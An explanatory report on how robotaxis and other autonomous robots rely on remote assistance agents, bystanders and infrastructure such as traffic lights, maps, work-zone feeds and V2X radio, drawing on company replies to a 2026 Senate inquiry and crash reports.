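# How deployed autonomous robots depend on remote operators, bystanders and infrastructure

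## What do robots described as autonomous still rely on?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person steering each movement. The best-known examples on public roads are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Other autonomous robots include driverless trucks, small wheeled robots that deliver food along pavements, and robots for household chores. Their makers usually call them autonomous, self-driving or driverless, but most still get help from remote workers, from people who happen to be nearby, or from the lights, signs and maps that other people maintain.

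### A robotaxi at a dark traffic light

The software in an autonomous vehicle repeats a loop of sensing, perception, prediction, planning and action many times a second. A junction where the power has failed illustrates what each stage has to do.

The vehicle's cameras record images, while its radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) return the positions of surfaces. Perception software then turns this data into a description of what is around the vehicle. At a failed traffic light, the software has to detect that there is a signal ahead and that none of its lamps is lit. This is harder than recognising a red light because the software has to detect that something is missing. A lorry in front of the signal, low sun on the lens or the gap between two flashes of a flashing red can all produce a similar picture. A map that marks where the signals stand helps the software distinguish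 a failed traffic light from a junction that never had one.

Prediction then estimates what others will do, such as whether the car on the left will stop or the pedestrian on the kerb is about to cross. Planning decides what the robotaxi should do next. Here it must drop the usual rule of going on green and treat the junction as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and they leave in order of arrival. It must then judge when its turn has come, which is easy with two polite drivers but much harder with forty impatient ones and a steady stream of pedestrians. Action carries out the plan by braking, steering and accelerating, and the loop then runs again on fresh data.

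A car can fail at either of the two middle problems, detecting that the traffic light is out and deciding what to do about it. It may drive straight through if its perception misses the dead signal, but even if it identifies the signal correctly, it may stay at the line because its planning software never finds an acceptable gap in traffic. A bystander can't tell by looking whether a car has stopped because of bad perception or overly cautious planning.

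Waymo's robotaxis treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but may also request a "confirmation check" before proceeding, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of a power cut in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that driverless cars generally stop when unsure. The vehicle can then wait and bring in a person.

### What "Level 4" promises

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from one engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016. SAE, a professional body for vehicle engineers, publishes it jointly with ISO, the international standards organisation. The joint edition (ISO/SAE International, 2021) lists "autonomous", "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic" as deprecated terms, but few people outside the committee have stopped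 using them.

The standard starts from the dynamic driving task, meaning the moment-to-moment work of driving. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) lists its parts: detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, controlling the vehicle's sideways and lengthways motion, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights and the like. This is roughly the loop above. The task excludes strategic choices, such as which waypoints to pass through on the way to a destination.

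An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. It may be able to do so only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. That domain might be the mapped streets of one city in any weather milder than snow.

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to Level 2 a person is driving, however much the car assists. From Level 3 the automated driving system performs the whole task while it is engaged. Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when something breaks or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. A Level 3 system may hand over to a person who stands ready. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the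 risk of a crash. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the current edition. A Level 3 car might manage to pull onto the shoulder by itself, she said, but it cannot guarantee this if the failure happens on a bridge with no shoulder. A robotaxi service confined to one city centre is a typical Level 4 case. A Level 5 system must meet the same requirement as Level 4, but with no limits on where and when it can drive.

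SAE International defines the levels of driving automation by the role that the design gives each party, whatever happens in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. The levels are therefore not a score for how good a system is, though people often read them that way. Level 4 requires the vehicle to stop safely when it cannot go on, but not to complete the trip. The level does not show how much help a vehicle receives, because a robotaxi that halts and waits for a remote worker's advice is Level 4 whether it does so once a month or every mile.

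### Remote assistance and remote driving

The 2021 edition of the SAE standard J3016 added two terms for help from a distance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the automated driving system (ADS) information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS still performs the whole driving task, including acting on the advice. In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs some or all of the driving task in real time, steering, braking or accelerating over a wireless link.

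Wendling gives the example of a robotaxi blocked by a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The robotaxi signals the fleet's operations centre. In remote driving, a worker there steers it round the vehicle with a joystick, using the car's cameras, whereas in remote assistance the worker sends instructions and the car performs the manoeuvre itself. The difference matters most when the connection is slow, because a late steering command reaches a car that has already moved, while a car waiting for advice is usually standing still.

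Experts disagree about how remote driving affects a vehicle's automation level. Wendling said that a vehicle that needs remote driving is Level 3. Bogdoll and colleagues put the vehicle at Level 1 or 2 for as long as the remote person drives. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats J3016's statement that "Remote driving is not driving automation". On any of these readings, the vehicle is not operating at Level 4 while someone drives it remotely.

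The line between remote assistance and driving is less clear than the definitions suggest. A remote worker who confirms that a traffic light is dead is helping to detect objects and events, which is part of the driving task. At Level 4 the ADS must perform that task by itself, so strictly the worker should not be helping with it. Bogdoll and colleagues noticed this problem with workers who label objects for a car, found no clear rule for it, and counted such help as assistance anyway. Waymo did not spell out what its confirmation check covers, but a check at a dark signal could easily raise the same problem. The vocabulary from BSI (2023), the British national standards body, sets a firmer outer limit by excluding the driving task, the fallback to a safe stop, and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. The car must therefore handle any emergency that unfolds in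 a second or two by itself, though a remote adviser could do little about those in any case.

### Three kinds of outside help

Remote people are the help that gets most attention. The worker who approves a path round the double-parked vehicle is an everyday example.

Robots described as autonomous still rely on physical help from people nearby. When a delivery robot catches a wheel on a kerb, for example, a passer-by may lift it free. Riders, shop staff and emergency crews do similar work, generally without pay from the robot's operator and often without instructions.

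Infrastructure signalling covers the lights, signs, cones, gestures, maps and data feeds that indicate what a robot may do. A common example is a row of cones closing a lane. A police officer waving traffic through a junction is a person on the spot, but the officer's hand signals also count as infrastructure signalling, which the robot's perception system has to interpret.

Remote operators, bystanders and infrastructure can stand in for one another, so losing one can increase the demand for the other two. When a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out, Waymo's cars sent more requests to remote staff, and police officers directed traffic by hand.

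### An old idea about automation

Engineers and psychologists described this arrangement long before there were robotaxis. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, studied it as supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a computer, watches, and makes occasional adjustments, while the computer does the continuous work through its own sensors and motors. In 1967, he and a colleague, Ferrell, compared it to a boss giving general directions to staff. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, considered it for underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, noted that one supervisor can serve many machines, which is also much of the commercial appeal of remote assistance. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote in *Ironies of Automation*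 (1983) that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they are the hard ones. The person who must do them has lost practice on the easy ones and has no feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually run plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get that feel. A remote worker who opens a stopped robotaxi's camera feed has no such preparation time. The problem is probably worse for someone who moves from car to car than in the industrial plants and cockpits Bainbridge studied, where one operator stays with one process.

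Customers may never learn of such work, as the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri point out in *Ghost Work* (2019). The title is their name for paid human labour behind services that look automatic, and the book draws on five years of research, with more than 200 interviews in the United States and India. In one example, which uses invented characters, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, so his morning selfie no longer matches the photo on file. The software suspends his account, and a woman in Hyderabad has a limited time to compare the two pictures and approve the match. Neither the driver nor his passenger knows that anyone intervened. The check itself was real, and Gray and Suri estimated that it occurred in about one in every hundred American Uber pickups, or roughly 13,000 a day. They also proposed a "paradox of automation's last mile", in which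 each attempt to remove human labour creates new tasks for people at the edge of what the software can do. This is a generalisation from the history of automation, and it does not prove that driving will always need human labour.

### What "hidden" means, and why dependence is not a defect

Companies that run robots on the road acknowledge that they use remote workers, but riders cannot see when those workers help. When Bogdoll and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, they could draw on safety reports, patents and publicity material, in which Waymo wrote of "Fleet Response", Aurora of "Teleassist" and Zoox of "TeleGuidance". Yet when a car pauses and then moves, a rider cannot tell whether the software found a gap or a remote worker approved one. Companies also do not publish how often workers help. All seven that answered a Senate inquiry in 2026 withheld the figure, according to *Remote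 Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so outsiders cannot tell whether a typical car uses remote workers hourly or monthly.

None of this makes the robots fraudulent, since human drivers also depend on outside help. They rely on the same lights and lane markings, follow the same police officers, let strangers guide them as they reverse out of tight spaces, and get stuck when the signals fail. Sheridan, in a text from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, held that people and automatic machines do better together than either does alone, and a car facing a blocked lane seems better off with someone to ask.

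A dependence can be judged by whether people know about it, whether anyone measures it, and whether the system copes when the help fails. Traffic lights do fairly well by that standard. Everyone knows drivers rely on them, a city can count their outages, and drivers have a rule to follow when a light goes dark. Remote assistance also has a fallback, the minimal risk condition, but the public has no count of how often vehicles need help, and a stopped car is a good fallback only if it stops somewhere harmless.

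## What happens when a robotaxi asks a remote operator for help?

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's public description of its remote assistance service, gives the example of a robotaxi whose software cannot determine which lane is closed at roadworks because the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave a fuller account on 17 February 2026, in reply to questions that Senator Edward Markey had sent to seven companies. Markey's office published the seven replies in one file, which begins with Gerardo Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Because the companies are describing their own work, the replies are better evidence of the rules than of how closely anyone follows them.

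### How a request starts

At Waymo, the car's automated driving system (ADS) starts the exchange. McNamara told Markey that agents do not watch a car, or a group of cars, for signs of trouble. The ADS sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help. It may do so even when it could proceed with confidence, so a request does not necessarily mean the car is having difficulty. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as checks on whether the cabin is empty or clean.

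Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a robotaxi requests it. At Tesla, either the passenger or the ADS can ask for help. Remote operators watch a queue, and internal software assigns them a car from it.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It attributed the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these figures don't show whether its cars ask for help less often.

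Waymo sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Agents must pass a test for each type, and the system blocks them from tools they aren't certified to use. Collisions and other complicated events go to the Event Response Team, a more experienced group based entirely in the United States. Ordinary agents work from a shared pool and usually spend a few seconds on one car before they return to the pool, so an agent who answers a question about traffic cones has not watched the car approach them.

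### What the car does while it waits

The ADS keeps driving and taking in new data while the request is open, so at the roadworks a van that pulls into the open lane may settle the question before anyone replies. McNamara said the average wait for a reply was "a matter of seconds". The network delay is only a fraction of a second each way, so the agent probably spends most of that time reading the scene.

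According to McNamara, the car resolves "a vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Waymo has not given a number, and in a passenger safety plan filed the year before, in *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), it claimed only "a majority". If McNamara is right, a count of requests would exaggerate how often people influence Waymo's cars, and McNamara gave this as one reason the count matters little. The share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did would be more useful. Markey also asked for that figure, but Waymo withheld it as confidential.

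A car stays stopped during some requests, such as the confirmation check at a dark traffic light. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides in the state, that the car waits until an agent has dealt with the request. Agents usually do so promptly, but during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 they fell behind and some cars sat waiting at junctions. McNamara's assurance that the ADS keeps making its own decisions while it waits is only technically true of those cars, since their software kept them stopped until a person replied.

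Motional's cars come to a safe stop when they ask for help, and they are stationary or moving very slowly during most help sessions. A driverless truck on a freeway has fewer good places to stop. Interiano, head of government relations at the truck developer Aurora, wrote that a missing reply should not affect the truck's safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection.

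### What the agent sees and how the agent can answer

A Waymo agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car's perception software has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the scene developed. If the software has missed a cone, for example, the agent can see it only in the camera pictures. Zoox's staff can also hear what the robotaxi's microphones pick up and see its planned next move. Motional limits its agents to the outside sensors and cameras.

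In the simplest cases, the agent gives the car a fact about the scene. When cones close a lane, for example, the agent tells the car which one, and the car plans its own way past. An agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complicated scenes, the agent suggests a path. Waymo showed an agent guiding a car onto a private driveway, which its cars don't normally cross, so that a truck could get through a narrow, blocked street. An agent can also help a car make a multi-point turn, or play a recorded message through the car's outside speakers to ask the driver in front to back up.

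In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car struck a pupil on foot, who reported minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

Motional's cars more often propose their own plan, which they send to the agent with a description of the situation. The agent approves the plan or suggests another. In a crowded pick-up area, for example, the agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get round traffic that the car would otherwise sit behind. The software then determines whether the car can drive the suggested path.

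### How the car checks the answer

The ADS compares a suggested path with what its sensors detect at that moment. Waymo offered Markey a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. McNamara wrote that before every software release, Waymo tests whether the system can reject unsafe paths. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, wrote that its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Zoox wrote that if a worker has been looking at a picture that is a moment out of date, the robotaxi will not act on guidance that conflicts with what is really there.

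This kind of check works better for suggested paths than for factual answers. The car can measure whether a cyclist is in the way, but it can't as easily check whether cones close the left lane, because that is the question it needed help with. Waymo says the car never relies solely on the agent's input, so the software may weigh a reply against its own estimate. In Austin in January 2026, a car acted on a wrong reply. It asked whether a school bus had its signals on, an agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

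If no answer gets the car moving, Waymo sends a roadside crew to fetch it.

Every company keeps some record of the exchange. Waymo logs each interaction and audits the logs regularly. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software and ties the recording to that person's user ID. May Mobility writes each proposal into the vehicle's log and records its agents' screens, but it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them after the session ends. Motional also turns plans that a person has reviewed into training data, hoping its cars will need less help later. These records should let an investigator reconstruct what a person saw and answered. But they stay with the companies, and the public learned of the "No" answer in Austin only because federal investigators published it.

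### What seven companies let the remote person do

The table sets out the rules that the companies described to Markey in February and March 2026.

| Company | What the remote person may do | Direct movement of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | None |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path; in rare cases direct it to move or stop | None |
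| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | None |
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions, request a lane or propose a path | Prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph, to clear a lane on a fast road |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car forwards or backwards | Take control at 2 mph or less, then drive at up to 10 mph |

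The companies in the first five rows all say that their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Motional also told Markey that it does not use remote assistance operators, but its "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents do much the same work as Waymo's. A company's wording can also understate its agents' power. May Mobility's agents only suggest or approve actions, but their approval lets a vehicle do something that its normal limits would have ruled out. Nuro gave no examples, so its description is too general to show how much power its agents have.

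Waymo's 2 mph tool is for a car that has stopped in a lane of a high-speed road and should be on the shoulder. Specially trained members of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at fixed steering angles. As of the February letter, nobody had used the tool outside training. McNamara presented it as an additional safeguard and wrote that no one at Waymo can start driving a car remotely. The 2025 safety plan stated more directly that Event Response agents can "remotely move" the car under strict limits. Prompting a car to move at a fixed steering angle comes close to remote driving as J3016 defines it.

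Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that, according to the letter, these workers had never moved a robotaxi on American roads. That is true of the 2 mph tool, but the claim could mislead readers because the paths that workers propose routinely set cars in motion.

Tesla is the only one of the seven whose remote staff may steer and accelerate a car as a driver would. Its letter of 26 March 2026 described direct control as a last resort, for use when every other intervention has failed and someone would otherwise have to fetch the car. The ADS has to grant access, and the system checks the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts commands. One of Tesla's answers allowed a takeover to begin at up to 2 mph, but another required the car to be stationary.

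### Crashes under remote control at Tesla

Information about how Tesla uses this power has improved since March 2026. Until that spring, Tesla withheld the written account in every crash report it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Electrek (2026) noted that Waymo, Zoox and May Mobility filed detailed accounts. In May, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers.

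In a third case, a Tesla Model Y stopped in a residential dead end in Houston in May and needed help to leave. 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, summarised Tesla's report of the incident. The car ended up on a grassy slope and touched a tree stump at 2 mph while the remote operator was trying to get it out. Nobody was hurt. Of Tesla's 22 crash reports, this was the first to list the operator as remote.

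The count had reached five by late November, according to the analyst Brad Munchen's reading of the federal data in his newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the remote operator took over, which fits Tesla's description of remote driving as a last resort. Two of the five reports identified the remote operator only in the written account, not in the field meant for it. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, although a person was driving.

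Two of the crashes happened before 22 January 2026, and so before Tesla replied to Markey's letter. He had asked about every crash in which remote help played a part, but Tesla did not answer that question. The Houston crash was trivial, and a 10 mph cap limits the harm a remote driver can do. But nobody can calculate a rate from five crashes while Tesla does not publish how often its staff take control.

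In more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021, Munchen found no account of a person driving remotely. This supports the companies' statements that they do not drive their cars from a distance. It does not show whether their remote operators give good advice, because a crash after bad advice would still be recorded as one in which the automated system was driving.

### Does the automated system stay in control?

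Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on the same day as the letter, argues that agents give advice when the car requests it and that the driving system can use or reject that advice. The letter adds that Waymo does not design these requests to help avoid collisions, and that the car brakes or swerves by itself regardless of what an agent has told it. This argument is persuasive for emergencies, because no remote adviser could react in time.

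Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo has answered the wrong question. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he points out that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. In his view, an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has completed part of the driving task and is therefore driving. He is also unconvinced by Waymo's description of advice as just one more input. The accelerator pedal has for decades been one of several inputs to the computer that sets the force at the wheels, and the person pressing it is still the driver.

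Koopman suggests that a car might count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds that a request lasts. That seems a poor fit, because a Level 2 driver has to supervise the car continuously, whereas a Waymo agent looks at one question and leaves. The pedal comparison is also imperfect, because a car does not normally check its driver's pedal input before acting on it. His main point still holds despite both objections, and Bogdoll and colleagues met the same problem with workers who label objects for a car.

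The companies are right that their software controls the steering, speed and braking, except during Tesla's takeovers and perhaps when Waymo's 2 mph tool is in use. But the remote agent can decide whether a waiting car sets off. At a dark traffic light, a waiting Waymo car moves on if the agent answers "yes" and stays in the junction if the agent doesn't answer.

Waymo's safety argument partly addresses operator mistakes, because a car that proceeds after a mistaken "yes" still brakes for whatever its sensors detect. But many traffic rules, including the one about school buses, require a driver to stop before there is anything to hit. If an operator wrongly tells the car that the school bus rule doesn't apply, the car loses that safety margin and must react in time to avoid a child who steps out.

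All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubted this because of the Austin case, in which a car acted on a false answer to a factual question. The case is weaker evidence about suggested paths, which a car can compare with its own sensor data. The companies were mostly referring to paths when they wrote about refusals, but none disclosed how often their vehicles refuse one. The evidence for this ability is therefore the companies' word and a few chosen examples, such as the cyclist video.

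Measuring how much operators' answers matter would be hard even with full logs. Waymo told the California commission that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain whether a car needed the help it received. A car may move off just after a reply because of the reply, or because the traffic cleared at the same moment.

Markey asked about crashes and near misses involving remote advice, as well as instructions and takeovers. Motional replied that remote assistance had played no part in any. Waymo treated the details as confidential, and Zoox referred him to its federal crash reports. Aurora and May Mobility answered that the vehicle, not their staff, does the driving, which leaves open whether a person's advice ever contributed to a crash.

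## Which signals from roads and buildings do robots depend on?

Many robotaxi requests to remote agents concern a signal the software cannot read with confidence, such as which lane a row of cones closes or whether a school bus has its lights flashing. A robot that reads its surroundings better needs those agents less, but it still depends on the people who maintain the lights, maps and data.

Robots get these signals in three ways. They detect some with cameras and other sensors, read others from a map stored before the trip, and receive the rest over a wireless link during the trip.

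| Route | Examples | Who keeps the signal correct | Common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Traffic lights, signs, cones, a school bus's fold-out stop arm, an officer's hand signals | Road authorities, work crews, bus drivers, police | Hidden, dark or ambiguous |
| Stored | Lane layouts, positions of traffic lights, speed limits, closed areas | Usually the robot's operator or its map supplier | Out of date |
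| Transmitted | Signal timing by radio, work-zone feeds, emergency-vehicle alerts, requests to avoid an area | Cities, states, emergency dispatchers | Missing, late or wrong |

### How a car reads a traffic light

Robots read traffic lights almost entirely with cameras, because the lamps are small and their colour is the signal. Lidar and radar mostly add information about position, according to the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

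A large junction may show a dozen lamps at once, some of them for a turning lane or the next street, and the car must identify the one that governs its own lane. A map can show which one that is. Waymo's *Getting the green light in Austin* (2016) explains that staff first drive a new area manually to record, among other things, how high the signals hang. The maps in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a research dataset that follows the German road code, link every light and sign to the lanes it governs.

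Fan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving*, built a system that combines map and camera on a cheap in-car chip:

1. A neural network takes the last three camera frames, draws a box round each traffic light and labels its state, such as red, green or off.
2. The software looks up where the light for the car's own lane stands. From the car's position and heading, it calculates where that light should appear in the picture.
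3. It draws a circle round that point to allow for error in the car's estimate of its own position.
4. Among the boxes centred inside the circle, it picks the one closest to the point and takes that box's state as the answer.

*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) calls this use of mapped positions a common strategy. The network needs less than 40 milliseconds per frame, and comparing several frames helps when a lorry briefly hides the lamp. It scored 79.6% on mean average precision, which measures how well its boxes and labels match those made by people. This score doesn't show how often robotaxis read lights correctly, since they have far more computing power and see each light many times as they approach.

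The planning software must then determine from the lamp's state whether a particular manoeuvre is allowed. A plain green light generally lets a car go straight on, but a car turning across oncoming traffic still has to give way. Most published methods omit this step, according to *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026). Zhao and colleagues found that most traffic-light datasets do not record which lane a light governs. Public tests therefore reveal much more about how well software recognises a lamp than about whether it applies the right rule.

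### Stale maps, dark lights and police officers

If a road crew moves a signal pole, the calculated point may land on empty sky or on the light for the next lane. When the map shows a light and the camera finds none, the car can brake as a precaution, according to tony-hou's (2020) notes on an early Google paper. Matching the wrong light is more dangerous because there is no sign of a problem. In a system like Fan's, the network may detect a newly installed light, but the map has no point to match it to.

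Waymo (2020) wrote that its cars compare the map with live sensor data, reroute when they detect a change and share the change with the rest of the fleet. This helps only after a car has detected the change, and *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described reliable detection of every local change as an open problem. Some rules are also hard to see on the street. In San Francisco, a car passing a bus stopped near a marked "Safety Zone" may not exceed 10 mph unless a sign indicates otherwise. Waymo wrote that it was adding these zones to its map.

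Camera software has few training examples of dark traffic lights to learn from. Fan and colleagues compensated with focal loss, which multiplies each training example's usual error by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If γ is 2, a common choice, a green light recognised with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual error, while a dark one with p = 0.3 keeps 49%. The rare, difficult cases therefore have more influence on what the network learns.

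Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages after the San Francisco power cut, when they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. This is a sensible use of transmitted data, because one signal that looks dark might be a camera error, but when a whole district of them looks dark during a known power cut, they are almost certainly out.

Police officers are harder to read, and their instructions override the lights. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found only one public dataset of police traffic gestures. It contains 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese signals. Bossen (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested general-purpose models that describe images in words on gestures. They scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect classification.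 A baseline using an expert's descriptions of the same gestures reached only 0.70. Those models are now old, and robotaxis run their own specially trained software. But the expert baseline suggests that many gestures are ambiguous even when an expert describes the movement well.

Futurism described a Waymo video in which a car crossed a dark junction on an officer's signal. One crossing does not show how reliably Waymo's cars follow such signals, and an Austin police leader has since complained that they often do not respond to hand signals, according to a summary by AI Directory. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to developers about vehicles that had failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. He rejected the idea that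 emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

### Work-zone data feeds

A data feed can report a road closure before a trip begins, whereas a car can detect cones only when it is very close to them. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) launched the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) so that road agencies would describe roadworks in a common format. According to USDOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*, the purpose is to get this information into vehicles for automated driving systems and human drivers.

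Each agency publishes a feed that other organisations can download. Each entry gives the work zone's position, start and end times, and effect on traffic lanes. Ohio's feed, described in OHGO's *Work Zone Documentation*, also has yes-or-no fields for whether a person or a roadside device has confirmed that work has started or ended. Without that confirmation, a car may avoid an open road where the crew never turned up, or plan a route through a road where the crew started early. Connected devices in the work zone can provide the confirmation by reporting when the zone is active and exactly where it is, according to the National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025).

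Federal regulation 23 CFR Part 511 requires states to gather and share data on traffic and travel conditions, but no federal rule requires agencies to use the WZDx format. USDOT's *Connected Corridors* stresses that each agency keeps control of its own data and platforms. It also reports that 35 states publish work-zone data in WZDx or its successor format, Connected Work Zones. The national registry held 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026).

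The count of 35 states probably overstates the benefit to robotaxis, because they do much of their driving on city streets, which a state's feed may leave out. *Extending the Wisconsin Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) to Local Roads* (Schwark, Collins and colleagues) describes an effort to fill that gap in one state. Austin, where several robotaxi companies operate, publishes its own feed, and the City of Austin (2024) catalogue entry shows an update in late November 2026. A count of feeds also doesn't measure what share of closures the feeds include.

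### Radio messages at junctions

Some traffic lights transmit their state by radio. This is a form of vehicle-to-infrastructure radio, the part of vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication that connects cars with roadside equipment. Utah DOT's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified CIs* (2026) describes three messages that an equipped junction broadcasts. One gives the state and timing of the signals, another gives the layout of the junction, and a third helps the car correct its satellite position.

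The car uses its position to find its lane in the layout message, which identifies the signal for that lane. It then looks up that signal in the timing message. Together, the two messages do the same job as the stored map and camera, and they can also indicate when the light is likely to change. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports that the radio link kept working during a demonstration in Texas in July 2026, when rain fell so heavily that drivers could barely make out the signals. This evidence comes from one storm and from the department that funds the programme, but a radio message doesn't depend on a clear view of the lamp.

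Few junctions offer this. Electronic Design's *Navigating the Road to Safer Intersections* (2024) reported that a draft federal plan aimed to equip 25% of signalised junctions by 2026. The United States has more than 300,000 such junctions, so the target meant at least 75,000. The final plan, USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), does not bind the states. Georgia, one of the more active states, has equipped over 1,200 junctions, according to METRO Magazine. ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* describes a project in Maricopa County, Arizona, that covers 750 junctions and about 400 vehicles. Unless many other states have moved much faster, the country is far short of the 25% target.

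The *Second Report and Order* from the FCC, the US communications regulator, moves these links from an older radio technology called DSRC to C-V2X, which comes from the mobile phone industry. Under the FCC timetable, the older roadside units must stop operating on 14 December 2026, so cities that installed them must replace them or lose the service. SAE's *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026) shows that technical guidance on the timing message was still a proposed draft in January 2026.

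### Requests to avoid an area

A fire can close a street within minutes, so the closure can't be entered in advance as a planned work zone. In San Francisco and Phoenix, dispatchers were emailing robotaxi companies the type and location of each emergency, according to Marketplace's *Seattle explores how to keep robotaxis from disrupting emergencies* (2025). Cities could not tell whether the companies used the information, a problem Armand Shahbazian of Seattle's transport department called "a little bit of a black box". Seattle, which may have 800 dispatches a day, began a pilot to send the data directly to the vehicles, with Waymo and Zoox as advisers.

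California lets emergency officials order driverless vehicles out of an area with an "emergency geofencing message". The rule has been in force since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The legal definition, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), allows any commonly available means of communication and any customary way of naming a place, such as a street address. A fire officer can therefore send a message easily, but the company has to turn the address into an area on the cars' map. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take longer to leave.

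### China's roadside sensors

China is building a more ambitious system, which it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration. Connected junctions in the United States mainly transmit the state of their traffic lights, although the Texas and Utah trials also covered warnings about pedestrians and cyclists. The Chinese system uses roadside cameras, radar and sometimes lidar to detect traffic for the car. In Ordos, in Inner Mongolia, a cloud platform combines this data with data from vehicles, according to China Services Info. This could alert a car to a cyclist behind a parked bus before its own sensors have a clear view.

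The government named 20 pilot cities in July 2024 and aimed for a unified framework by 2026, Caixin Global (2024) reported. Beijing's project alone covers 6,050 junctions and costs 9.94 billion yuan, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024). The average is about 1.6 million yuan a junction, including whatever else the budget pays for. An industry employee quoted in Caixin's *In Depth* put the equipment for one junction at up to 500,000 yuan, and the article noted that most cities are less able than Beijing to pay for large projects.

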